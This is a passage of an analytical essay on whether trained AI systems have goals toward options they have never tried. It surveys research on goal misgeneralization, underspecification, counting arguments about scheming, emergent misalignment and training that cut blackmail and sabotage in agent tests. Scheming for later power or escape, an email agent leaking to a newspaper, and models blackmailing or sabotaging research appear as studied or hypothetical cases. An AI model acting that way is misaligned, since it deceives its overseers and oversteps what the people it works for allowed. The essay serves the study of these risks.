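So the tie in the closed cage is a limit of the measure, and doesn't show that the goals are the same or that the mouse has neither. The score depends only on what the mouse does in the situations it meets, so two networks could tie there even if their weights would send one through every hatch and the other through none. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, describing the score as a measure of evidence and writing that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. They suggest that changing the environment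 and watching how behavior changes might separate true goals from ones that merely happen to fit. They also point out that any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing exactly the actions it performs. They avoid such trivial goals by leaving the system's own actions out of the utility function. Another option is to penalize complicated utility functions, which is close to Lewis's preference for natural contents.

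In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further, concluding that goal-directedness is not an objective quantity and that a score only measures how well a formal model fits a system. They imagine a grid with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. The mouse scores zero, but no behavior could score higher there, so the score can't show that the mouse doesn't want cheese. The example only weakly supports their conclusion, because adding cheese would soon distinguish a hungry mouse from an aimless one. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that a failure to measure something may only mean that the model is inadequate.

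Rajcic and Søgaard's stronger point concerns how finely anyone can describe a goal. The mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. An experimenter could test some of these possibilities by swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse first. But they also ask whether someone who wants to obtain cheese would be satisfied with the legal rights to it. For a simulated mouse, that question has no answer, because nothing in its weights or behavior relates to ownership.

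## Whether a goal is an inner cause or a pattern in behavior

A mouse that cared far more about being outside than about cheese would behave in a closed cage just like a mouse that mainly wanted cheese. Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* describes two views of belief that can also be applied to goals. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that observers can make educated guesses about. The wish to leave would then be a difference inside the two mice, even while they behave alike. On the second, having a belief is like having style or talent, so whether the first mouse wants to leave would depend partly on how people interpret what it does.

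### Goals as inner causes

Suppose the mouse's network is a planner. It calculates where each short series of moves would take the mouse, looks up a stored value for that place, and starts on the series with the highest value. Cheese has a value of 10, bare floor 0, and being outside 50. The value of 50 has no effect while the cage is closed, because no series of moves leads out. When a hatch opens, that value will make the mouse go through it, as long as the network can calculate that moving up from the square below the hatch leads outside.

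According to goal realism, what the mouse would do at a hatch depends on the value it already gives the result and its prediction of what the move does. A planner can use an option it has never practiced, which is why goal realism makes untried options look so worrying.

But the 50 still needs an explanation, since no run in a closed cage ever used it and so no reward ever adjusted it. Like the digging weights, it would be left over from the seed, and another seed might have made it −50. A planner is more worrying if training did shape the value that matters. Suppose rewards taught the mouse to value open floor, because cheese was easier to reach there, and the network treats everything outside the cage as open floor. Going through the hatch would then give the mouse far more of something it already pursues.

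Researchers have found inner plans that affect how real networks behave. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that pushes boxes around a grid. Its network seemed to represent, for each square, which way the agent would move there, or that it would never go there. When the researchers added the pattern for "never" to squares on the shortest route, and a pattern for a direction that led toward a longer one, the agent took the longer route instead of the short one it normally took. This is good evidence that the plan causes the behavior, but weaker evidence for a stored goal that the plan serves, since a network could plan routes without keeping a separate record of their purpose.

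Reading an inner state is easier than showing how it affects behavior. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, navigate to a goal square in grids written out as text. From the numbers inside the model, they recovered a coarse map, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and several planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with the map and the planned moves. But a network can carry information that it doesn't act on, so Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat inner representations and dispositions to act as separate things to look for.

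*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses language agents in a simulated town called Smallville that store their memories and goals as English sentences, which anyone can read. One agent, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, went around the town inviting every resident and asking what activities they would like. According to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a desire is an inner state that is about something and that causes behavior roughly as common sense expects. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the agents' written goals are desires in this sense.

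Such a goal can concern an option that doesn't exist yet. If the email agent's memory contained the sentence "You want the public to hear about faulty brakes", a realist could point to that sentence months before the office connected the tool. The weights would still determine how the model responded to the sentence, so two models with different weights could read it and act differently.

### Goals as patterns

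In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope reject goal realism in favor of goal reductionism, the view that an AI learns many rules of thumb, each triggered by particular situations, and that a goal is a compact description of the resulting behavior. On this view, someone, possibly the AI itself, attributes the goal after the behavior occurs.

Belrose and Pope's main example is an imaginary hospital planner that does have an explicit inner score. A language model writes N plans for an operation. A classifier, trained on past plans, estimates how likely each one is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They think the system may still not behave as if its goal were to avoid lawsuits, because its behavior depends on which plans the language model tends to write as well as on how the classifier scores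 them.

To see how the two interact, suppose the language model writes an ordinary plan 90 percent of the time, a cautious plan 9.9 percent of the time, and, 0.1 percent of the time, a plan where staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. The classifier scores the endless cleaning plan best, the cautious plan second, and the ordinary plan worst.

| Plans written (N) | Picks an ordinary plan | Picks a cautious plan | Picks endless cleaning |
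|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 35% | 64% | 1% |
| 10,000 | almost never | almost never | over 99.99% |

With a small N, the score only makes the system favor some of the plans the language model would have written anyway. With a large N, the system finds a plan that the classifier wrongly scores highly. Belrose and Pope expect that even then the system would not hack the server that runs it or blackmail the hospital's managers. The classifier learned what distinguished safe plans from risky ones in old hospital records, and a plan that included hacking could always score better by replacing it with more checks and cleaning.

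The example does show that a score inside a system need not be what the whole system pursues in the world. How far that applies to other systems depends on what does the scoring. This classifier judges a plan by features associated with few lawsuits in the past. If the hospital replaced it with a program that predicted each plan's consequences, deleting the patients' records might score highest, even if nobody had ever tried it, because that would make malpractice hard to prove. Belrose and Pope grant that real networks would be more complicated than their planner, but think that any inner search would still amount to an internal classifier selecting among internal computations.

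They also doubt that training would produce a separate place for a goal. A network with such a place would have to keep information that would only matter if it had some other goal, and networks trained as a whole for one task usually do better than networks assembled from reusable parts. One critic replied that evolution also shaped organisms as wholes, yet they have distinct parts.

Under reductionism, what a system wants can depend on options it has never tried. Belrose and Pope hold that a system's goal can't change without a change in what it would do in some *possible* scenario, and a cage with a hatch is a possible scenario. Two mice that behave alike in every closed cage can therefore have different goals, if one would leave through a hatch and the other wouldn't. A realist says that the first mouse would leave because it wants to be outside, whereas a reductionist says that the fact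 that it would leave is part of what makes it true that it wants to be outside.

A goal that is only a pattern in behavior may still help predict what happens at the hatch, because a pattern in some of a system's behavior can be a good guide to the rest. Another reader of the essay imagined a chess program that had never promoted a pawn to a knight, which is rarely a good move. The program's past moves alone give no reason to expect it ever will, but if we describe it as trying to win, we can predict that it will when a knight would win the game. Belrose and Pope likewise expect a model's behavior to follow goal-like patterns in its training data, though they leave open which pattern the model would follow in an unfamiliar situation. We need an answer to that question for the email agent, because its training data contains several patterns for how employees act when they find something troubling.

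### Three replies to the reductionist

Carlsmith objects that reductionism may leave out something ordinary about people. Someone who buys a plane ticket because they want to go to New York is thinking about the trip and how the ticket will get them there, and both thoughts help explain the purchase. If an AI reasons toward its goals in the same way, its goals are inner causes in a fairly full sense, regardless of what the hospital planner example shows.

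A second reply is that goals can be reduced to something other than behavior. Physicists reduce the temperature of a gas to the motion of its molecules, not to the readings of thermometers. Belrose and Pope acknowledge in a footnote that a reductionist could identify goals directly with brain states. For a network, that would mean identifying them with something in the weights or in the calculation. A researcher could then look for the mouse's attitude to hatches without opening a hatch.

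The third reply concerns how precise a goal has to be. Belrose and Pope think goals are too fuzzy for there to be a fact about whether a frog wants flies or black dots. The reader with the chess program answered that a powerful AI with the same fuzzy goal would still act, and might build an enormous structure in space to produce flies that are also black dots. When the same act serves every candidate goal, the act can be predictable even if no fact determines which goal the system has. This helps with options like gaining money or influence, which serve many ends, but much less with the hatch or the newspaper, where "write what the employee would approve" and "get problems to someone who can fix them" call for different acts.

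### What Dennett and Stalnaker would say about a closed option

Dennett doubted that one has to choose between treating a goal as an inner object and treating it as a mere manner of speaking. *Real Patterns* uses centers of gravity as a comparison. A ring's center of gravity is a point in its empty middle. Nobody could find it by cutting the ring open, but it helps predict how the ring will balance.

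Dennett's method for predicting a system, the intentional stance, is to work out what a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires would do, and to expect the system to do that. He holds that if this works well, the system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". *Grokking the Intentional Stance* stresses that how well the method works for a given observer is an objective matter.

An observer can apply the stance to an untried option as soon as someone has described it. An observer who has predicted the email agent's letters well for months by assuming that it wants to keep the office out of trouble would naturally predict that it won't write to a newspaper. But two sets of desires can fit the record equally well and give different predictions about the new option. The observer then has to make the option available and see what the agent does, or take what Dennett calls the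 physical stance, which for a network means calculating the answer from the weights.

Stalnaker, whose theory of "if" sentences picks out the nearest possible world, also defined desire. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote the definition, it comes to this:

a system desires P exactly when it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring about P if its beliefs were true.

Because the definition mentions a disposition, a system can have a desire that it has never had the chance to satisfy. Acting on a mistaken belief that it has the chance also counts toward the desire, as when the email agent writes its drafts to get a story printed, wrongly believing that they go to a newspaper.

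The harder case is an agent that *rightly* believes it can't send email. If its beliefs are true, nothing it does will get the story printed, so there is nothing for it to be disposed to do. A prisoner who is sure the walls are unbreakable is in the same position, but surely may still want to get out. Stalnaker's phrase "whatever they are", which he applies to the beliefs, suggests a way around this. We can ask what the agent would do under different beliefs, including whether it would write to the newspaper if it came to believe that it could. That seems the right question, but it assumes that learning about the tool would change only the agent's beliefs, not its desires.

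Even a letter to the newspaper would not show what the agent desires. The agent might write one because it wants to expose the fault in the brakes, or because it wants to please the employee and believes the employee would like the story to get out. Stalnaker defines belief and desire in terms of each other, so an observer has to fit both to the agent's behavior as a whole.

### Whether anyone can measure a goal

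Rajcic and Søgaard argue that anyone who follows Dennett has to give up on measuring goals objectively, because several interpretations of a system can be equally good if each predicts well in its own context. They add that the simplest models fail once there are two mice. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse has to know which before deciding what to do.

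Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that goals can be found by looking inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that so many different sets of weights can serve the same goal that a network's goal can't be identified from its internals. The experiment gives limited support for this conclusion, because sorting points into two groups is hardly pursuing a goal, and they admit that the failure may lie with the classifiers. Arghal and colleagues did recover maps and plans when they looked at the numbers a network produces while it works, instead of its raw weights.

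Their other argument against looking inside a system for its goals is that part of a goal may lie in the outside world. A mouse that has learned to search for cheese may represent only something yellow. Its insides would then match those of a mouse that searches for yellow plastic, and the two would have different goals only because they had lived in different places.

The conflict with Dennett is smaller than it first appears. The observer chooses the list of candidate goals and the set of situations, including whether to count cages with a hatch. Once those are fixed, how well each candidate predicts the behavior doesn't depend on the observer.

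### Clean and messy goals

How much we can infer from a goal about an untried option also depends on how the system is organized. Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, describes two extremes. A clean system has a goal in one place and a separate engine that can work toward any goal put there. A messy system has a tangle of impulses, habits and rules of thumb, in which it is hard to tell a goal from a belief or a skill. Carlsmith does not find the distinction perfectly clear and treats it as a matter of degree.

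Messy systems tend to be "sphex-ish", a term that comes from a wasp that mindlessly repeats a routine. Their behavior seems to serve a goal but stops serving it when circumstances change slightly. Carlsmith puts people somewhere in the middle. A person can often do an unfamiliar task decently on the first try, which takes flexible reasoning, but the same person may want no cookies until they walk past the jar. Similarly, a bond trader with well-practiced instincts can outperform one who reasons through every trade, but do badly when trading cryptocurrency.

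In a clean system, knowing the goal helps a lot in predicting what the system will do with a new option, because the engine will work out whether the option serves that goal. In a messy system, a new option triggers the same habits as whatever it resembles. If the mouse has one habit of following walls and another of heading for gaps, a hatch may trigger both. The weights still determine which habit the mouse follows, but there may have been no answer beforehand to whether it *wanted* to leave, since neither habit was about leaving.

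Messiness matters for scheming too, because a schemer's good behavior has to depend on a calculation that it will help the schemer get what it wants later. If the good behavior is mostly habit, it depends little on that calculation. Carlsmith compares two workers on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and takes the job to earn money for animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Fred will probably do the job better, since Bob's compassion interferes even when he is trying hard. An AI that behaves well only as a means to something else might perform worse for a similar reason, though spies and other people do good work for causes they despise.

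Carlsmith also describes an agnostic who declines to attribute any goal to the system. The agnostic grants that the system reliably gets high reward in training and will do something outside training, but won't predict that those actions will point in any one direction. "It's a policy", the agnostic says. Carlsmith thinks that much of the discussion of AI risk assumes more than the agnostic grants, and that this assumption might be badly wrong for networks nobody yet understands.

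### Different motives with the same training behavior

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a 2025 blog post, describes motives without settling what they are made of. It calls any computation that influences an AI's actions a cognitive pattern, and predicts that training will strengthen the patterns that lead to actions that get them strengthened. A motive is a pattern that favors whatever actions it predicts will lead to a particular result. The post presents this only as a model of how inputs lead to outputs, and notes that one can redescribe any policy as a collection of such motives.

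Three kinds of motive do equally well in the simplest version of the model. A fitness-seeker pursues reward, or something closely tied to being selected by training. A schemer has a different long-term goal and gets high reward in order to have influence later. A kludge is a mixture of narrow motives, such as passing tests and pleasing users, that together happen to earn full reward. In a clarification from May 2026, the author emphasized that when there is one best way to behave in training, all three behave that way. They can behave differently when the options change. Given the email tool, a reward-seeker would look for signs of what earns a high score, a schemer would probably avoid sending a letter that got it shut down, and nobody could predict what the kludge would do without knowing which motives it contains.

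Some tests can distinguish between a model's possible motives before a dangerous option appears. For example, developers could credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker should accept, even if it expects the developers to retrain it afterward for doing so, but a model that wants to keep its influence should refuse.

The post also sketches a measure of how much influence a pattern has in a given situation:

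influence = KL(action probabilities without the pattern ‖ action probabilities with it),

where KL is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and is zero when they are the same. The author offers it only as an illustration, but it makes clear what selection can't do. A piece of the mouse's network that did nothing except send it through hatches would have zero influence in every closed cage, so rewards there would neither strengthen nor weaken it. A schemer's motive is different because it guides behavior all through training. The clarification adds that the model leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives, which may turn out to matter most.

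### Whether the system would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Applying this test doesn't require finding a goal inside the system or summing up what it has done so far. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly is ideal for blocking the water, but it isn't an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

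They illustrate the test with a mouse on the middle one of three squares. There is ice, so the mouse ends up where it chose to go 75 percent of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time and on the left otherwise. Its chances of getting the cheese are therefore

choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70;
choosing left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30.

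If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips 75 percent of the time, the two figures swap. A mouse that is trying to get the cheese, and has learned about the ice, should now choose left. The test can also distinguish ends from means. Suppose the experimenters make it so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

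A thermostat alone fails the test, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with the process that created it passes, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained with rewards. The training process is an agent, but the policy is frozen once training ends and generally isn't one.

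If hatches with cheese behind them had been present throughout training, the mouse would probably have learned to use them, but that is a fact about the training process, not about the mouse's current weights.

A language model's weights are frozen too, but one can still tell it that its actions have new consequences. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people usually change what they do when they learn this, which they can do simply by being told. In one of the experiments by Arghal and colleagues, a locked door blocked the way to the goal square, and the model fetched the key in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model picked up the key in only 17 percent of runs, although its weights were the same.

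The adaptation was imperfect. Without the door, 75 percent of the model's wrong moves were still toward the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key about 67 percent of the time. The grids also looked different with and without a door, so the model may have been responding partly to how the grid looked rather than to what the key could do. A stricter test would keep the grid the same and change only the sentence that explains what the key does.

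Kenton and colleagues accept that what their method finds depends on which variables go into the description. If the policy covers only how the model responds to the grid, and the explanation of the key is a way of informing the model, then the policy adapts, and a language model can pass the test within a conversation, at least for effects it understands. One could object that the model's policy never adapts, since it is a single fixed function from text to probabilities and the sentence about the key is just more text. But we could say the same about people if we treated everything that ever happened to them as one long input.

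The office could try this on the email agent. Suppose the agent has just written to a newspaper, and the office tells it that the paper has closed and nobody reads its mail. If the agent wants the story to come out, it should look for another paper. If it was only acting out a familiar scene in which an honest employee writes to the press, it may send the same letter again. If an agent passed such tests for many different effects, an observer would have some reason to expect it to use its next new option for the same ends, as long as it knew what the option does.

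## How trained systems extend their behavior to new situations

People who doubt that a system has settled goals for an untried option often call its behavior toward that option arbitrary, which can mean at least three things. Behavior is *seed-dependent* if a training run that differed only in its random seed would have produced different behavior. It is *unreasoned* if nothing the system aims at or takes into account explains it. It is *unpredictable* if nobody could have said in advance what the system would do.

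Behavior can be arbitrary in some of these ways but not others. Once someone removes the block on digging, whether the mouse digs depends on the training seed and not on any reason, but an engineer with the weights can calculate it exactly. A chess program trained from any seed might play the same move for an excellent reason, even though no expert expected it. Behavior that depends on the seed is still determinate, because the weights from each seed give a definite answer.

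Testing a single system can't reveal seed-dependence, however many tests it takes. Suppose ten mice from ten seeds leave by a hatch half the time on average. If p is one mouse's chance of leaving and p̄ is the average over the seeds, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = (variance of p between seeds) + (average of p(1 − p)).

The left side is 0.25. All of it comes from differences between seeds if five mice always leave and five never do, and from the random choice of moves if each mouse leaves half the time. A developer who trains one mouse and opens the hatch a thousand times gets a very accurate estimate of that mouse's p but no information about the other nine.

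### Agents that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game where the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. A program generated a wide variety of levels, so the agents couldn't rely on memorizing a few series of moves, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agents could reach. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

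A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), shows how easy it is to misread such a result. Its agent, trained on 100,000 levels, got the coin in 59.13 percent of the levels where the coin could be anywhere. A baseline agent got it 55.50 percent of the time, so the trained agent's score is little evidence of an interest in coins. The paper suggests the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

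The training record fits "get the coin" and "go right" equally well, much as Goodman's emeralds fit both "green" and "grue". Langosco and colleagues found the same behavior with several different seeds, so in this case the training method favored going right, and the result did not depend on the seed. They expect an agent to learn a stand-in instead of the real goal when the stand-in is easier to learn, for example because it depends on simpler features or because the agent gets feedback on it more often.

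Some of these preferences would have been hard to predict. In another experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. They chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so color influenced their choices more than shape did. Someone who knew only the training record could reasonably have guessed either. But if agents trained with different random seeds behave consistently, anyone who has watched one choose can predict what the next will do.

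It took little to change what the CoinRun agents learned. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to seek it. The difference in reward was tiny. Suppose an agent that ignores coins still runs into about half of the moved ones, and otherwise always succeeds. Its success rate in training is then

0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99,

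compared with 1 for an agent that seeks coins. A gap of about one percent was enough for training to favor coins over going right.

An untried option never appears in training, so the more relevant experiments test agents in situations that training left out. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins throughout the level, including the four-fifths where they had never encountered one. But the amount of variety an agent needs differs from task to task. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese in a maze appear anywhere in a region around the top-right corner, their agents kept relying on its usual location until that region was quite large.

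One experiment bears on whether the agents had a reason for going right. Training used an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest next to the end wall, and a visible coin did not discernibly change them. When the wall was made permeable, an actor seeking what the critic rated highest should have stayed beside it, but the actor went straight through all 114 times it got there. So the critic's estimates were not its reason for going right. But the critic plays no part in choosing moves after training, so the agent may still have had going right as a goal of its own.

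Behavior that makes no sense to a developer can still have a goal behind it. In one game, agents used keys to open chests and earned points only for the chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When researchers tested the agents with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, though half the keys were useless. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. A goal of collecting keys explains this behavior well, even though nobody meant to train the agents to have one.

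### The same training with a different seed

In other experiments, the seed made a large difference. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from BERT's weights and learned from the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small final part that gave the answer.

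All 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on new examples of the kind they had trained on, and two copies gave the same answer about 93 percent of the time on average. The researchers then tested the copies on sentences designed to expose a shortcut. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the words match will answer that it does. On pairs like this one, where guessing would get 50 percent, the copies scored between 0 and 66 percent.

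That is clear evidence that behavior depends on the seed. The copies had nearly the same ordinary scores, so nobody could have used those scores to predict which copies would rely on the shortcut. But McCoy and colleagues found reasonably consistent results on five of the new test's six main categories. The large differences were in the sixth, where checking for matching words gives one answer and attending to grammar gives another.

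*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues on the same 100 copies. The copies that relied on grammar and the copies that relied on the shortcut lay in separate "basins", regions of weights that fit the training data well, with worse-fitting weights between them. This suggests that the seed mainly determined which of two broad solutions a copy reached, and that the copies were not spread at random among the countless functions that fit the data.

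D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for the same effect in many kinds of system. They call a training method underspecified if it can produce many systems that do equally well on new examples from the same source as the training data. They distinguish this from a flaw in the data that pushes every system toward the same mistake, as when a program for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Every well-trained program would learn to use such marks if they helped in training, so retraining with a new random seed would not fix the problem.

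They trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network called ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed. They also made 30 versions of a larger network called BiT, which started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the final round of training. The table shows the average accuracy for each group and, in brackets, the standard deviation between copies. ObjectNet is a collection of photos of familiar objects in unusual settings.

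| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On pixelated images the ResNet copies differed about 24 times as much as on ordinary ones. Starting from a large pretrained network reduced that difference but increased the difference on images with altered contrast. Copies with similar average scores can still respond differently to the same photo. The ResNet copies had almost identical scores on ObjectNet, yet two of them gave different answers to about half the photos, compared with 16 percent of ordinary photos. Some of that disagreement arises because two copies can both be wrong in different ways.

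D'Amour and colleagues also found this effect in ten copies of a program they trained to detect signs of diabetes-related eye disease in photos of the retina. Two of the copies had nearly identical error patterns on photos from the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different ones on photos from a new, fifth type. A hospital that tested both copies using only the first four camera types would have had no reason to prefer either.

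None of these systems was choosing whether to use a new power. The equivalent test for the email agent would be to train many copies from different seeds, connect the tool to each, and compare how often they write to newspapers. The older experiments suggest that copies are likely to agree when one solution is much easier to learn, as in CoinRun, and may disagree when two are about equally easy. Seeds can matter even when copies share most of their training, as McCoy's did. D'Amour and colleagues trained five BERT models from scratch, then ran the final round of training 20 separate times from each. The seeds at both stages affected how much the models relied on gender stereotypes.

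### Counting the ways to go wrong

If many functions fit the training record, training may seem likely to find one that behaves badly in new situations. Carlsmith made an argument of this kind in *Scheming AIs*. He argued that a schemer, an AI that behaves well in training so that it can gain power later, could have any of a great many goals, while an AI that behaves well for other reasons needs a fairly specific one. There are therefore "more" possible schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, so other things being equal, we should expect to get a schemer.

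Belrose and Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning gives false predictions about how networks handle new examples. Networks usually do well on new examples, and wider networks usually do better than narrow ones. But a network that handles new examples correctly has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that has merely memorized its training data can do almost anything elsewhere, so there are vastly more networks of the second kind. By the counting argument, training should therefore nearly always produce networks that memorize, and larger networks should do worse because they can represent more bad functions.

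Real networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment that shows this, in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on the training data but got less than 53 percent right on a further test set, where guessing would get 50 percent. A network trained in the ordinary way got 98.5 percent. The poisoned networks' weights were usually close to those that ordinary training finds, so training passes near many bad solutions without ending up at one.

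For Belrose and Pope, the mistake in both counting arguments is the principle of indifference, which tells people to treat all possibilities as equally likely when they have no reason to favor any. What matters is the number of networks of each kind multiplied by the chance that training produces any one of them:

P(kind) = (number of that kind × chance of each) / (the same product summed over all kinds).

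Carlsmith's reply uses an example that fits this formula. A man eats out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about his tastes might put the chance that he ate Chinese food at 1,000 in 1,101, or about 91 percent. If he is 50 times as likely to choose any given Mexican restaurant as any given Chinese one, the chance falls to 1,000 in 6,001, or about 17 percent. Carlsmith argues that the count is a sensible starting point for someone who doesn't know the man's tastes. Learning that he went golfing last week, in a city with far more cinemas than golf courses, is no reason to stop using the count for restaurants.

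Carlsmith grants that the argument for schemers is not very rigorous. But he thinks the failure of the argument about memorizing would count against schemers only if whatever leads training away from memorizing also leads it away from scheming. If training favors networks that behave consistently, a schemer may qualify, since it pursues the same goal before and after it gets a chance to escape. If training favors simple networks, schemers might even have an advantage, because their goals can be very simple. Belrose and Pope think the biases researchers have observed count against schemers. Networks tend toward functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, but a schemer must change its behavior dramatically in response to a subtle sign that it could now escape. They put the chance that scheming arises on its own at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

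The poisoned networks are good evidence that ordinary training constrains how a network behaves on new examples. Networks that fit the same training data can behave very differently elsewhere, and if ordinary training chose among them arbitrarily, results on new examples would vary enormously from seed to seed. However, the test examples in that experiment were of the same kind as the training examples. All 100 of McCoy's BERT copies passed a test like that, as a schemer would, yet they differed on sentences of a new kind. An untried option is by definition a new kind of situation, so success on ordinary test examples is weak evidence about it.

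CoinRun is closer to the case in dispute, and a reader of Belrose and Pope's essay used it to support their argument. The coin had moved in only a few training levels. Countless strange policies would have collected it in those levels and behaved differently everywhere else, but the agents learned to go for the coin. Another reader replied that CoinRun agents are far too simple to scheme, so they can't show whether training would favor schemers among systems capable of scheming.

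That reader also argued that counting and simplicity lead to the same conclusion. A design that specifies "the goal is" and leaves the rest blank is shorter than one that specifies "the goal is helpfulness", and whatever random numbers are already there fill the blank. For example, the planner mouse's value for being outside was left over from its seed. Such a system could have a definite goal and act for a reason, but the goal would depend on the seed.

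In May 2026 the blog post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* returned to the dispute with an old puzzle by Joseph Bertrand. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random straight line between two points on a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle. The answer is 1/3 if "random" means picking the two end points at random, 1/2 if it means picking a random point along a radius and drawing the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if it means picking the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. There is no right answer unless we know how the line is picked. The post concludes that people should study the process that selects an AI's goals instead of counting the goals.

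A commenter objected that friendly goals would be a tiny share of almost any reasonable list of possible goals. The post's author replied that very few of the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution produces legs again and again. The author conceded that counting gives some evidence, but that this evidence is weaker the less the count reflects how training works. That seems right. A counting argument can justify people's uncertainty about what a system will do when given an untried option, but it can't show that the system's behavior varies with the random seed or that the system has no reason for what it does.

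### When a narrow lesson spreads

Language models can generalize from narrow training much further than their developers expect. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuned model also behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. On a set of selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, and some claimed that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

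In a comparison run, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as flawed, but the model didn't become misaligned in other conversations. Whether misalignment spread seems to have depended on what writing the code implied about the writer, since hiding a flaw from someone who trusts you is malicious and supplying an example for a class is not. This counts against calling the broader behavior unreasoned, at least if that means it had no intelligible connection to the training.

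In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why models learn the broad lesson when the narrow one would do. To get a model to learn only the narrow task, they had to add a penalty for changing its behavior elsewhere. The narrow solution fit the training data less well and was easier to disrupt. Models trained on different harmful data also ended up with much the same internal pattern for general misalignment, which is hard to explain if the outcome is just an accident of a particular run. Yet experts surveyed before the original result was public failed to predict it, even though training turned out to systematically favor the general solution.

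### Advice that changed actions

Good behavior can spread in the same way, though that depends heavily on the training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 further training on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in tests. In these tests, the model has a goal and some tools, and can advance the goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

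| Examples in the further training | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI turns down a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| An AI turns down a similar temptation and discusses its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| A user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because misbehavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent, even though every example showed an AI doing the right thing in a situation much like the test. In the last row's conversations, the AI advised a user on a situation where breaking a rule or getting around oversight would help the user reach a reasonable goal. The AI had no tools and no temptation of its own, but training on this advice worked about as well as training on near-copies of the test with 28 times as many tokens.

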